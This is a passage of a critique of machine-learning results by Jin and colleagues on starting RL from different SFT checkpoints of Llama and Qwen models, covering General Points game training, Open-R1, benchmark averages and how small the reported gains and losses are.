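The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests a test of only 70 questions. If so, the rise from 65.71 to 71.43 amounts to four more correct answers.

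A second result matches the game more closely. In General Points, RL helped only when it started from an intermediate SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues also started RL from five checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Open-R1. These are the averages of the four benchmarks they report for every checkpoint:

| SFT checkpoint | Before RL | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
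| 200 | 53.4 | 53.5 | +0.1 |
| 600 | 50.5 | 52.7 | +2.2 |
| 1,400 | 49.6 | 50.8 | +1.2 |
| 1,800 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 0.0 |
| 2,400 | 48.5 | 46.5 | −2.0 |

RL again helped at the middle checkpoints and did harm at the end. The changes are small, but the same pattern appeared with different data, a different model and a different RL algorithm, which makes it more credible. The headline result for this smaller model, a recovery from 41.98 to 43.57 on six benchmarks, uses checkpoint 600, the most favourable of the five.

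Training on mathematics has no equivalent of the conflict between card rules in General Points, so the similar losses after Open-R1 must have a different cause, perhaps the habit of long reasoning. A remedy that works in the game, such as varying the card values, may therefore have no equivalent in other kinds of training.

Scores from Jin and colleagues may also show game training harming general ability. They tested Llama and Qwen on five public benchmarks at the early SFT peak, at the end of SFT and after RL. They do not name the training task, but elsewhere in the paper they train Llama only on General Points, navigation and matrix problems, so it was probably one of these. Llama's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 81 to 62 during SFT and recovered to 69 after RL. Every score is a whole number, which suggests 100 questions per benchmark, and with that many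 questions the fall would be about three standard errors. Most of the other changes are small enough that they could be chance, and Qwen's instruction-following score rose from 63 to 67 during SFT and to 70 after RL.
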